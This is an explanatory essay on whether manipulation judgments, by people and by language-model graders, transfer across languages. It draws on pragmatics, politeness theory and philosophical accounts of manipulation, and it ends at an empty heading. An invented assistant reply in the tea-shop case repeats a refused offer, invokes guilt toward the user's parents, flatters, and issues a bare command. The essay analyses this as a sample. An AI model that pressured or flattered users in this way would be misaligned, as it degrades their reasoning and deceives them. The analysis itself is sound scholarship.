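# Whether judgments of manipulation transfer across languages and cultures

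## Meaning beyond the literal words

A manipulation judgment is a verdict that a message is manipulative, meaning roughly that it influences its reader by bypassing or degrading their reasoning. People judge one another this way every day, and they now judge AI systems' replies this way too, as do automated graders, the language models that developers use to label or score another model's output. People and graders rely on markers, which are features of the wording such as insistence, an appeal to guilt, a small untruth or a disrespectful tone.

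A judgment of manipulation transfers between languages when the same conduct rightly gets the same verdict in both. This matters in practice because the same models answer people in many languages, while developers wrote most of their lists of bad behaviour in English. If a marker of pressure in English is ordinary courtesy in Tamil, a grader using an English list will wrongly flag it as manipulative. The grader may also miss forms of pressure that aren't on the list.

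The most relevant discipline is pragmatics, which studies what people do and convey with words beyond their literal meaning. Cross-cultural pragmatics compares these uses of language across communities. Both build on the ideas of the speech act and implicature, which come from twentieth-century philosophy of language.

### Speech acts

A speech act is what someone does in saying something, such as requesting, offering, warning or apologising. The idea goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who objected in *How To Do Things with Words* to treating every sentence as a description of facts. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, and it would be odd to call the sentence true or false.

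Most speech acts carry no such label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". Anyone who knows English understands the sentence, but may still wonder whether the speaker is predicting, commanding or threatening. Austin called this the force of an utterance, and distinguished it from both the utterance's meaning and its effect on the listener. If the sentence is a command, it remains one whether the listener feels ashamed, buys an alarm clock or ignores it.

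Austin had a rough test for distinguishing an utterance's force from its effect. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that the bull is loose", but nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you". The encyclopedia excludes convincing and insulting from the class of speech acts on similar grounds. Manipulating seems to belong with them, since nobody manipulates a listener by announcing it. If so, no form of words amounts to manipulation in the way that "I promise" normally amounts to promising, and a marker can at best be evidence of manipulation.

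The force of an utterance depends on convention. Austin's conditions for a speech act to succeed include an accepted procedure, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances, and the right people to invoke it. Linguists disagree about how much these conventions vary between communities. Yamuna Kachru's *Culture and Speech Acts* (1998) sets out two positions. Bruce Fraser and colleagues held in 1980 that every language gives its speakers the same basic set of speech acts, and that languages differ in how and when people perform them. If so, a translator can always find the counterpart of an English offer and need only ask whether an offer is appropriate. Anna Wierzbicka denied in 1985 that speech acts are comparable across cultures at all. If she is right, an English offer may have no exact counterpart, and "the same conduct in another language" is an approximation.

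A sentence can also perform two speech acts at once. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, gives the example "I want you to do it", which states what the speaker wants and thereby makes a request. Linguists use the word "directness" for how openly the wording shows which speech act the speaker is performing, so "Do it" is more direct than "I want you to do it". Listeners have to learn which indirect forms count as requests in their community. According to *VakyArth* (2026), a test of how well language models handle pragmatics in Indian languages, speakers in South Asia make particularly heavy use of indirect speech acts to be polite.

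### Implicature

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) to explain how listeners understand more than the words themselves say. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver understands that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, although the passer-by has said neither.

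Grice's explanation assumes that people in a conversation cooperate to some degree. They expect one another to give as much information as the purpose requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Grice called these expectations maxims. The driver can reason that the remark about the garage would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought it might be open. Nothing suggests that the passer-by is being unhelpful, and the passer-by knows the driver can work this out. The passer-by has therefore conveyed that the garage may be open.

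The driver needs more than English to work out the implied meaning. Grice's list of what a listener relies on includes the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share that knowledge and know that they share it. Two people from different communities may lack this shared knowledge. Sarcasm is one example, because a sarcastic remark conveys roughly the opposite of what the speaker says. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Joshi and colleagues in which Indian linguists' sarcasm labels differed from those of American annotators.

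In Grice's account, a speaker can break a maxim blatantly, so that the listener notices and looks for another meaning, or quietly, which is liable to mislead the listener. The metaphor "You are the cream in my coffee" is a blatant breach and deceives nobody. But listeners can recognise an exaggeration as blatant only if they know what people normally say on such occasions, so an exaggeration that is obvious in one community may go unnoticed in another. Grice also observed that speakers can cancel an implicature ("but I think it's shut today") and that an implicature is often indeterminate because the speaker could have meant several things, which makes hints easy to deny and hard to grade.

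### Two kinds of pragmatic failure

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas called it "pragmatic failure" when a listener does not understand what a speaker means by what they say, and she divided such failures into two kinds.

In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker intends one force and native listeners usually hear another. Often the speaker has carried over a form that works in their own language. Thomas (1984), in *Cross-cultural discourse as 'unequal encounter'*, argued that such failures sometimes make non-native speakers seem domineering to English-speaking equals, because they unknowingly use features that native speakers associate with a superior addressing a subordinate. These speakers do not mean to dominate, and a different phrase would have avoided the impression.

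Sociopragmatic failure occurs when people have different views of what a situation permits, including what one may ask of whom, which subjects are private, and how much one person owes another. Suppose a guest from a place where people freely discuss income asks a new acquaintance what they earn. The acquaintance understands the words and recognizes them as a question, but thinks the answer is none of the guest's business. Better phrasing would soften the question, but the two would still disagree about whether anyone should ask it.

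The developer of an AI system can treat a pragmalinguistic failure as a translation fault and repair it, but a sociopragmatic failure requires the developer to choose whose view of the situation the model should follow, which making the model more fluent does not settle.

The sources of a misunderstanding are hard to separate in practice. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) compared statistical models of how people from different cultures interpret the same utterances. The best-fitting model allowed both the literal meanings of words and pragmatic habits, such as the weight listeners expect speakers to give to being informative, to differ between cultures. Neither difference was enough alone. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the term for social motives did not play a significant role. Both factors concern how people interpret wording rather than what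 they think a situation permits, so the division differs from Thomas's. Still, the result suggests that even the part of the problem that looks like translation involves more than finding the right word.

### A language is not a culture

Speakers of the same language can follow different norms for using it, so terms like "English norms" and "Hindi norms" are misleading. Indians and Americans who speak English share most of its grammar and vocabulary, but they belong to different linguistic communities, groups of people who share both a language and norms for using it. Misunderstandings can arise between them even when nothing is translated. Sharmin Khan's *Guide for Multilingual Student Writing* lists ten noticeable differences between Standard American English and Indian varieties to reduce such misunderstandings between teachers and students at an American university.

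In 1993 Kachru used a questionnaire to ask students in Delhi and Singapore how they would make requests in English in nine situations from student life. The usable answers came from 40 students in Delhi and 72 in Singapore. About 30 percent of the Indian requests were direct, against about 8 percent of the Singaporean ones. Yet in seven of the nine situations both groups favoured the same indirect strategy, asking whether the listener can or will do something, and they differed in how often they departed from it.

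*Lexico-Grammatical Variation in the Use of REQUEST Strategies* (Offergeld, 2009) examined about 1,500 letters to the editors of Indian and British newspapers, and also found direct requests far more often in the Indian letters. Different manners could explain this, but Offergeld also considers that British English has been losing verbs of obligation such as "must" since the middle of the twentieth century, and that Indian English may have kept them. An Indian letter could then sound more commanding to a British reader even if its writer was no more inclined to command than a British writer. Questionnaires and newspaper letters differ from conversation, but *Requests in Indian and Sri Lankan English* (Degenhardt, 2021) used recordings of actual speech and also found measurable differences from British English.

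These results seem to clash with the claim in *VakyArth* that South Asians rely heavily on indirectness. Kachru's breakdown by social relation may partly explain the difference. The Indian students leaned towards direct requests with strangers of unequal status and towards hints with strangers of equal status. Neither "Indians are direct" nor "Indians are indirect" summarizes this pattern well, and a grader given either as a rule would make mistakes. Kachru adds that directness is not always impolite.

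None of these three studies included Americans, but *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared raters in India and the United States directly. Raters from both countries judged the same 990 chatbot conversations on 24 safety questions, with 40 raters for each conversation. Judgments differed significantly by region, and the American raters agreed with one another more closely than the Indian raters did. Nationality was not the only source of variation. Men and women also differed significantly, and of the 19 raters who took part in both rounds of the study, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. The questions concerned safety in general, so the study is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

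Judgments can also vary with language within one country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems in English and in local languages, reports that Korean raters agreed with each other much more when the prompts were in English than when they were in Korean. The agreement scores were above 0.9 for English and about 0.5 for Korean, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Perhaps people make finer distinctions in their first language and so find more to disagree about.

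Politeness norms differ even between British and American English. According to earlier research reviewed in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), British speakers say "please" routinely, while Americans often avoid it, particularly where one party has power over the other. The paper warns that an AI system attuned to one set of politeness norms may serve some speakers of a language worse than others.

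### A reply with four features

An invented case will help to keep the discussion concrete. A user tells an AI assistant about a plan to leave a salaried job and open a tea shop. The plan is reasonable but ordinary, and it has no estimate of the rent. The assistant offers to draw up a savings budget, and the user declines. The assistant then replies:

> "I can still draw up that budget for you. Your parents gave up a great deal for your education, and you owe it to them to be careful. Your plan for the shop is brilliant. Send me your monthly expenses."

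The reply repeats an offer the user has refused, mentions what the user owes their family, praises the plan more than it deserves, and ends in a plain command without any respectful form. An English-speaking grader with a list of markers could mark these four features as insistence, guilt, flattery and disrespect.

Each tick depends on an assumption about how people use and understand the words. The repeated offer is pressure if the refusal was final, but in some settings people refuse once out of modesty and expect to be asked again. The sentence about the parents implies, in the way Grice described, that refusing the budget would be ungrateful. A reader who thinks family obligations belong in any serious decision about money may find the reminder apt, while another may find it outrageous. Their disagreement is sociopragmatic. "Brilliant" misleads a user who takes it as an assessment, but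 not one who hears a conventional kindness.

The command "Send me" is neutral about rank in English, but a Hindi translator has to choose among verb forms that express different degrees of respect. A careless choice could add an insult that the English lacked, and even a careful one could remove any brusqueness it had. So it is not obvious which Hindi version counts as the same conduct.

Who is speaking also matters. An aunt who said all this over dinner might be doing what aunts in her community do. Austin's conditions require the right person as well as the right words, and no community has had long to settle whether an AI system may speak to people as an aunt does.

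Some of the four features may be wrongs that the user could fairly complain of in any language, and others may be matters of manners, which can be corrected but vary from place to place. *Pluralis v0.1* makes a similar distinction in its scoring by rating cultural appropriateness separately from safety, because a reply can be entirely safe and still inappropriate. The inflated praise is hard to classify because it is untrue, yet untrue praise is good manners in many places. The bare command is also hard to classify, since changing a verb ending could fix it, but people also use bare commands to show contempt. The repeated offer and the reminder about the parents are even harder to place. The four features may also have an effect together that none of them has alone.

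## Politeness theory and the dispute over whether it is universal

The best-known attempt to explain polite and rude language in every society with a single theory is Brown and Levinson's (1978) *Universals in language usage*. They studied three unrelated languages, English, Tamil and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and found that speakers of all three soften requests and criticisms in remarkably similar ways. They explained the similarity by two wants that they took to be common to all people. If they are right, the repeated offer and the bare command in the tea-shop reply go against the same wants in every reader, and communities differ only in how much they mind. Many critics think the theory wrongly treats English manners as universal.

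### Face and the acts that threaten it

Face is the public self-image that people claim for themselves and expect others to respect. The concept is Chinese, and according to *Facework Differences Between Chinese and American* it goes back at least to the fourth century BC. Brown and Levinson took it from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided it into negative face, the desire to act freely and not be imposed on, and positive face, the desire to be liked and approved of. "Negative" here refers to freedom from interference and implies no disapproval.

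A face-threatening act is a speech act that by its nature endangers someone's face. Orders, requests, advice, reminders and warnings threaten the hearer's negative face, because they put some pressure on the hearer to act. Offers do too, because the hearer must accept or refuse them and may end up in debt to the speaker. Criticism, contradiction and ridicule threaten the hearer's positive face. Speakers can also endanger their own face, for instance by apologising, which admits a fault.

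All four features of the tea-shop reply fit this scheme. The repeated offer, the command and the reminder about the parents threaten the user's negative face. The reminder also threatens positive face by implying that the user has been careless. The praise appeals to positive face, though Brown and Levinson counted even compliments as possible threats, since someone who admires a thing may want something from its owner.

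### Five strategies

Since people can't avoid such acts altogether, they choose how to perform them. Brown and Levinson ranked five strategies from the one that does least to protect the hearer's face to the one that does most. Someone who needs a neighbour's ladder can:

1. ask baldly: "Lend me your ladder."
2. use positive politeness, which shows liking or common ground: "You always have the right tools, mate. Can I borrow your ladder?"
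3. use negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "I'm sorry to bother you, but could I possibly borrow your ladder for an hour?"
4. go off record, that is, hint: "I can't reach my gutters."
5. say nothing and do without the ladder.

A hint lets the speaker deny having asked for anything, and lets the neighbour offer without being asked. A bald request is clear, and Brown and Levinson noted that it earns the speaker credit for honesty and avoids the danger of seeming manipulative. So a softer message isn't always less suspicious. The compliment in the second request, for example, is polite, but it is also meant to help the speaker get a ladder.

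### Adding up the weight

The choice of strategy depends on how serious the threat is. Brown and Levinson expressed this as a sum:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the face-threatening act. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act to be. A sensible speaker goes further down the list of strategies as W increases.

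Suppose a student asks someone to read an essay by tomorrow, and each quantity has an invented score from 1 to 5. In society A, teachers treat students almost as equals, but everybody guards their free time. In society B, teachers rank far above students, and people expect to help with one another's work.

| Society | Hearer | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Teacher | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
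| A | Classmate | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | Teacher | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| B | Classmate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Now suppose people in both societies ask baldly up to a weight of 5, use positive politeness at 6 and 7, and use negative politeness from 8 to 10. Students in both places will approach a teacher with apologies and hedges. A student in A will ask a classmate in a friendly way, while a student in B will just say "Read this by tomorrow." A visitor from A would think B rude after overhearing only classmates, or very polite after overhearing only requests to teachers, even though people in both societies follow the same formula.

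Pilots behave much as the formula predicts. The linguists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked captains and first officers how each would get the other to change course around a thunderstorm. The captains overwhelmingly gave commands, while the first officers hinted.

The sum is a simplification. Leech and Larina, in *Politeness: West and East* (2014), observe that cultures with steep differences of rank tend to have less social distance between people, and vice versa. If so, D and P don't vary independently, though a simple sum might suggest that they do. Leech and Larina also list factors that the formula lacks, such as the strength of people's rights and obligations. For example, asking a teacher to read an essay is different when reading it is the teacher's duty than when it would be a favour.

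### Distance and power when the speaker is an AI

It's unclear what values D and P should take when the speaker is an AI system. A user can give an assistant orders and end the conversation at any time, which suggests that P is high and the assistant should be deferential. But a user who asks about a symptom or a lease depends on the assistant's knowledge much as a patient depends on a doctor's, so in those cases the assistant seems to have more power. Distance is also hard to assign, because some users consult an assistant daily and tell it things they have told nobody else, yet it isn't a friend or a relative and may not remember anything they said.

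Brown and Levinson also assumed that both parties have face and that each can damage the other's. An assistant has no obvious face to lose. A person who says "I'm sorry to trouble you" gives up a little dignity, which may be part of why the words soothe the hearer. It is an open question whether they have the same effect when the speaker gives up nothing.

An assistant can leave its relationship with the user vague in English but not in Japanese or Korean, where nearly every sentence requires a verb form that expresses some view of that relationship. The developer of a Korean assistant therefore has to settle on values for distance (D) and power (P), if only by default. Users in different countries may also see an assistant as a clerk, a servant or a teacher, and then the same words would carry different weights even if every other custom were the same.

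### Japanese forms that speakers have to use

The theory treats politeness as a choice speakers make to offset a threat. Two Japanese linguists, Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto, denied that this describes their language. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, pointed out that a Japanese speaker has at least three ways to say "Today is Saturday", which differ only in the form of the verb "is". The right one depends on who is listening. Stating the day of the week doesn't threaten anyone's face, so the polite forms can't be there to offset a threat unless every sentence in Japanese counts as a threat.

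In 1989, Ide drew a more general distinction between two kinds of politeness: volition, the strategic kind that Brown and Levinson describe, and discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), which means using the forms that the ranks and roles of those present require. Earlier work by Ide and colleagues had found discernment more prominent in Japanese and volition more prominent in American English.

Matsumoto went further and argued that the desire to keep others off one's territory is alien to Japanese culture, where one's place in relation to others matters instead. One piece of evidence was the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which literally means something like "please treat me favourably". Brown and Levinson's account would class it as an imposition because it is a request, yet it is very deferential.

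In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* (2003), Pizziconi disputed the example on grammatical grounds. The greeting contains a humble verb form that speakers use for actions that benefit the other person. A student can use this form to offer to write down classmates' e-mail addresses for a teacher, but it sounds wrong in an offer to write the teacher an essay, because the essay doesn't benefit the teacher. The word *doozo* provides similar evidence. Adding it before "open the window" makes the sentence an invitation to go ahead, whereas an apology makes it a request for a favour. The greeting therefore presents the hearer as someone important enough to grant favours, which is positive politeness and fits the theory.

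Pizziconi also collected Japanese examples of negative politeness that use no honorifics, which are word forms or verb endings that mark respect or social distance. Japanese speakers can ask "May I leave now?" instead of saying "I am going to leave now", and they can phrase a warning to move back from the platform as a request. These habits would be hard to explain if respect for other people's territory were alien to Japanese speakers.

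This reply rebuts the strong claim about territory but not the "Today is Saturday" example. Two other defenders of the theory argued that a superior's high P adds weight to anything one says to them, but, as Pizziconi objects, that doesn't explain why a remark about the day would be a threat at all. More plausibly, honorifics satisfy a rule about the relationship, and speakers can also use them for effect, for instance to sound refined when talking about their own room. If so, a grader can infer little from a polite verb ending in a model's Japanese reply about whether the reply is meant to placate the user, because the verb has to have some ending.

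### Chinese face and the charge of Anglo bias

The Chinese objections concern what face consists of. Yueguo Gu argued in 1990 that offers, invitations and promises do not ordinarily threaten a Chinese hearer's negative face. A host who presses a guest to stay for dinner is being warm, and the guest may refuse more than once before accepting, much as in the Persian courtesy called *taarof*. Mao (1994), in *Beyond politeness theory*, argued that Chinese face has social and moral meanings that the two wants don't capture. Mao proposed instead that people's behaviour leans towards one of two ideals, a social identity shared with others or individual autonomy, and that the direction differs between cultures. *Face and politeness phenomena in the changing China* cites a similar 1997 analysis by Jia, who described Chinese face as relational, communal, hierarchical and moral.

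Some of this disagreement is about words. Chinese has two terms that English translates as "face", *mianzi* and *lian*, and Hinze (2012) argues that Chinese politeness isn't about either of them. If so, a richer account of *mianzi* is no objection to a theory of politeness, but a theory that explains politeness by face needs another reason to apply to Chinese. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, similarly argues that some of the debate would go away if scholars separated the everyday idea of politeness from the technical term.

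But Gu's point about offers does not depend on words, and Russian invitations support it. Russians tend to press an invitation where the British would leave room for a refusal. Leech and Larina quote an English dinner invitation in which the host tells the guest not to worry if they have other plans. To a Russian this could sound insincere, as if the host hoped the guest wouldn't come. A considerate Russian host might instead say that coming to the party is mandatory.

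The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued that English speakers phrase requests as questions because they prize personal autonomy, and that Brown and Levinson built this local value into their theory as negative face. She has since given a similar account of the English word "pressure". According to Haugh (2005), the vast majority of critics who work on languages other than English say that the theory's emphasis on autonomy reflects an Anglo-American idea of politeness.

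Brown and Levinson (1987) reissued their study as *Politeness*, with a new introduction surveying the research since 1978. The introduction predates the main objections from Matsumoto, Ide, Gu and Mao, but Brown and Levinson had already faced the general charge of bias. They maintained that both wants are universal, while allowing that cultures differ in which acts threaten face, who has a special claim to protection, and what personal style people admire. Even in 1978 they had expected cultures to apply the shared principles differently. A society that values sincerity, for example, will take honest disapproval less hard, so such disapproval has a lower R there.

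This defence can accommodate the Russian host, since Russians may give invitations a very low R. But it also makes the theory harder to refute. If culture determines which acts are threats and how serious each one is, almost any custom will fit the formula once someone has chosen the right values. The theory is informative only where researchers can measure D, P and R before checking what people say.

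### Politeness as the hearer's judgment

Some later scholars argued that an utterance is polite if the people who hear it judge it so, and that these judgments depend on what is normal in the group. They questioned whether politeness belongs to a speaker's choice of words. The nearest Japanese equivalent of the English word "polite" also has different connotations, so a Japanese speaker and an English speaker asked to rate the politeness of a message in their own languages may be rating somewhat different things.

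Leech and Larina handle this with two scales. People can judge absolute politeness from the sentence alone, for example by ranking "Could you possibly help me?" above "Help me". Relative politeness depends on the norms of the situation. "Could I possibly interrupt?" scores high on the absolute scale, but it may come across as cold sarcasm when said to relatives who are monopolising the conversation. A list of markers can at best measure absolute politeness, while a user who complains about an AI reply is usually reacting to its relative politeness.

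Misjudgments can also go in the other direction. Jenny Thomas described English-speaking teachers in Russian classrooms who asked students "Would you like to read?" and got the answer "No, I wouldn't." The students took a conventional English command for a real question about what they wanted, and meant no rudeness.

Leech and Larina argue against the view that politeness is entirely in the hearer's judgment, because without some common pattern it would make no sense to speak of "politeness" in different cultures. Hearers' judgments are also fairly regular, at least in experiments that ask people to rate requests.

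### What people say and how they rate it

The largest early comparison was the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP), associated with Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper. The researchers gave people in several countries written dialogues with a line missing and asked them to fill it in with a request or an apology. They then classified the requests as direct, conventionally indirect (such as "could you"), or hints. *Australian English Requests*, a summary by CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the Australians were the least direct of the groups compared, which included speakers of Hebrew and Canadian French. About 90 percent of the Australian requests were conventionally indirect or hints. CARLA adds that this doesn't make Australians more polite.

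Other comparisons also place English at the indirect end of the range. Chalupnik (2011), in *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, lists Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew as languages whose speakers use direct requests more than English speakers do. This partly supports the charge of bias, because a list of polite and impolite forms based on English will make many other languages look brusque. But the contrast depends on the situation. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, gave English, German, Polish and Russian speakers the same situation and found strong agreement on conventionally indirect requests, even though earlier writers had described direct requests as central to Polish and Russian.

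Brown and Levinson's ranking implies that more indirect requests are more polite, which would make hints the most polite way to ask. Blum-Kulka, in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), tested this with speakers of Hebrew and English, who rated ways of making a request for directness and for politeness. On the directness scale, where higher numbers mean more indirect, hints averaged 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventional forms such as "can you" averaged 3.0 and 2.7, so people heard them as fairly direct. Yet both groups rated the conventional forms as the most polite, ahead of hints, and direct requests came across as impolite.

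Blum-Kulka explains this by arguing that hints impose on the listener. Someone who hears "I can't reach my gutters" has to work out what the speaker wants, while "Can you lend me your ladder?" shows respect for the listener's freedom without making them guess. The Israelis rated hints as less polite than the Americans did, which Blum-Kulka connects to the Israeli ideal of *dugri*, or straight talk, which people associate with sincerity. She left open whether clarity is part of politeness everywhere or only in some cultures.

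Koreans who judged requests by a similar method also did not find hints the most polite. But they did not consider some conventionally indirect forms polite either, and they found statements such as "I want you to do it" both direct and polite. Their ratings therefore don't support the idea that conventionally indirect requests are always the most polite.

Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang tested the formula on Koreans and Americans. In 1990 they compared how people in the two countries perceive different request strategies and what they infer from them about the relationship between speaker and hearer, and found broadly similar perceptions. In 1992 they varied the relationship and the size of the favour. People in both countries became more polite as the hearer's power, the social distance and the size of the favour grew, but Koreans adjusted more than Americans did to power and distance.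 Societies A and B in the worked example differ in the same way. An average level of politeness for Korea would hide this, because Koreans are more often indirect with superiors and less often with juniors.

Power also mattered more than nationality in research on how people try to get their way. *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* surveyed 138 American, 41 Japanese and 44 Korean students. All three groups preferred direct strategies and kept indirect ones as a last resort, and the students' sense of their own power predicted which strategies they reported using. The result counts against the stereotype that East Asians are indirect, but it is weak evidence about Japan or Korea as a whole because the groups were small, included only students and relied on self-reports.

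### The manners of language models

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used Brown and Levinson's categories to compare people with language models. In their scenarios, one character asks another for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation or a song. The researchers specified the second character's true opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and whether that character wanted to be informative, kind, or both. In another version, they specified no goal.

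In a first experiment, models chose from eight fixed answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models reproduced many human preferences, including using negation to soften a bad verdict. But they sometimes did this even when the goal was only to be informative.

In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote answers in their own words. Another 156 people preferred the model's answer to the human one in 66 percent of trials. The models also tailored their answers to the stated goal at least as well as the human writers did.

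Zhao and Hawkins then sorted the answers by strategy, using language models to label them and people to correct the labels. When the performance was good, people mostly dropped negative politeness, such as hedges and other distancing phrases, and praised it directly. The models used more praise too, but they kept more of the negative politeness. A listener might take such hedged praise to mean that the speaker was less impressed than they really were.

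The evaluators evidently didn't mind, since the researchers found no significant difference in strategy between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. People's preferences are therefore a poor test of whether a reply misleads. The characters in the scenarios were also human, so the study shows how models write when they speak for a person, but not how people react to the same words from an AI. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, and all the answers were in English. If newer models have the same habit in Russian, where leaving the other person a way out can sound insincere, Russian readers may well react worse to it.

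### What is shared and what varies

The evidence best supports the claim that people take more care over a request when the hearer has more power over them or when the favour is larger. Americans and Koreans both do this, to different degrees. Pizziconi similarly argues that Japanese speakers protect face with much the same devices as speakers elsewhere, but differ in what counts as losing face and how openly they have to attend to it. Most of the tests used questionnaires, and they cover few of the world's languages.

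How polite a given wording is varies much more between languages. In English, "Send me your monthly expenses" is a bare command. Russian speakers politely ask strangers for help with an imperative, provided they use the respectful form of the verb and add the word for "please". A grader can therefore check in any language whether a request is blunter than its speakers would normally make it, given the relationship and the size of the favour, but it can't reuse the English answer.

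Repeated offers raise a different difficulty, because the formula assumes that a threat to face exists and measures how serious it is. An English speaker may feel that the assistant is intruding when it offers the budget again, while a reader used to hosts who insist may feel looked after. A developer cannot tell from D, P and R which of these a user feels, and so has to find out from the community whether an offer counts as an imposition there at all.

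## What manipulation is and how people in different countries recognise it

Manipulation is different from rudeness. "Send me your monthly expenses" may offend a user, but it hides nothing and is easy to refuse, whereas confidence tricksters are usually very polite. So a grader that could measure politeness perfectly in every language would still need a separate definition of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several, and some make the verdict depend more on local norms than others, so the choice of definition matters for whether judgments transfer.

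### How manipulation differs from other kinds of influence

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to have an operation. The doctor could use any of five kinds of influence:

- Rational persuasion means giving people facts and reasons and letting them weigh these for themselves. The doctor explains the test results and the risks.
- Coercion, as Sunstein defines it in *Manipulation*, involves the threat or use of force. The doctor threatens to have the patient held in hospital. Coercion is usually open, and nobody is fooled.
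- Nudging means changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option available. The doctor says that 90 percent of patients survive, and not that 10 percent die.
- Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. The doctor invents a test result.
- Manipulation, in a case much like one that the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described in 1986, could consist of making it plain that a refusal will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced, but agrees in order to stay on good terms.

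These categories overlap. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds to the rough definition in the first section that the influence must be deliberate, and it treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about nudges. Some defend the doctor's choice of figures because one of them has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) argues in reply that some bumping is inevitable on a crowded train, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

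### Three accounts of manipulation

The oldest idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) but very little in ordinary life. A more useful version equates manipulation with hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend this version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). But it excludes nagging, which people usually notice. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, hidden or not, would be too broad, since it would include dressing up for a job interview.

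In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) proposed that manipulators try to give people faulty mental states. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Trying to move someone away from these ideals is manipulative, even when done by telling the truth. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off. The reminder is accurate but irrelevant, and Jack makes it because Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious.

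The relevant ideals are those of the person doing the influencing. Noggle compares this with lying, since someone who sincerely says something false isn't a liar. Noggle later extended the account to pressure, arguing that nagging works when people give in against their own better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake.

*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing so. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is a manipulator by this definition. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

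### A guilty daughter and a hurried customer

The philosopher Anne Barnhill described a case on which these accounts disagree. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her she will make her parents sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel that way. She cancels the trip.

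If manipulation has to be hidden, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because she can see exactly what he is doing. He also isn't manipulating her by Noggle's 1996 definition, because he sincerely believes her guilt is appropriate. Klenk counts the case as manipulation, but this seems to require assuming that Mike would have said the same thing even if it had given Janice no reason to stay at home.

Suppose a used-car seller is offering a discount that really does end at six o'clock. At half past five, the customer starts reading the part of the contract about repairs, and the seller picks that moment to mention the deadline. Those who require only a hidden intention would call this manipulation, because the seller hides the reason for bringing up the deadline just then. For Noggle, it depends on what the seller thinks the customer should be attending to, so the seller is manipulating if he wants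 to distract the customer from the repair clause, but not if he thinks the customer would hate to miss the discount. For Klenk, the seller manipulates if he chose the remark only because it gets people to sign, even though the deadline is a genuine reason to decide quickly.

By Noggle's definition, a father who privately thinks that his daughter owes him nothing manipulates her if he uses the same words that Mike uses innocently. Where most parents believe that grown children should defer to their parents' fears, more of them will say those words sincerely, so the words will less often be manipulative. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that a definition of this kind must consider whether the influencer's ideals for the other person are valid. The objection is strongest when the two people hold different norms, because a sincere speaker may never have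 considered how things look to the listener. But an objective standard would have to specify how much guilt a daughter should feel, and Noggle doubts that any such standard exists.

Klenk's definition requires a view about what counts as a reason, though not about the right amount of guilt. Communities may disagree about whether a parent's fear is a reason for an adult to cancel a holiday, so the definition narrows the disagreement about norms but doesn't remove it.

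Klenk's definition has a practical advantage for AI systems, because it is unclear whether a model has ideals for its users in Noggle's sense. Klenk asks instead what explains the choice of method. By this definition, a recommendation system that selects whatever keeps people watching is manipulative, whatever its designers intended. Klenk admits that the definition might count too much of what generative AI does as manipulation. Applying it also requires knowing how a system came to produce a message, which a grader who sees only the message has to guess.

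### From a definition to a list of markers

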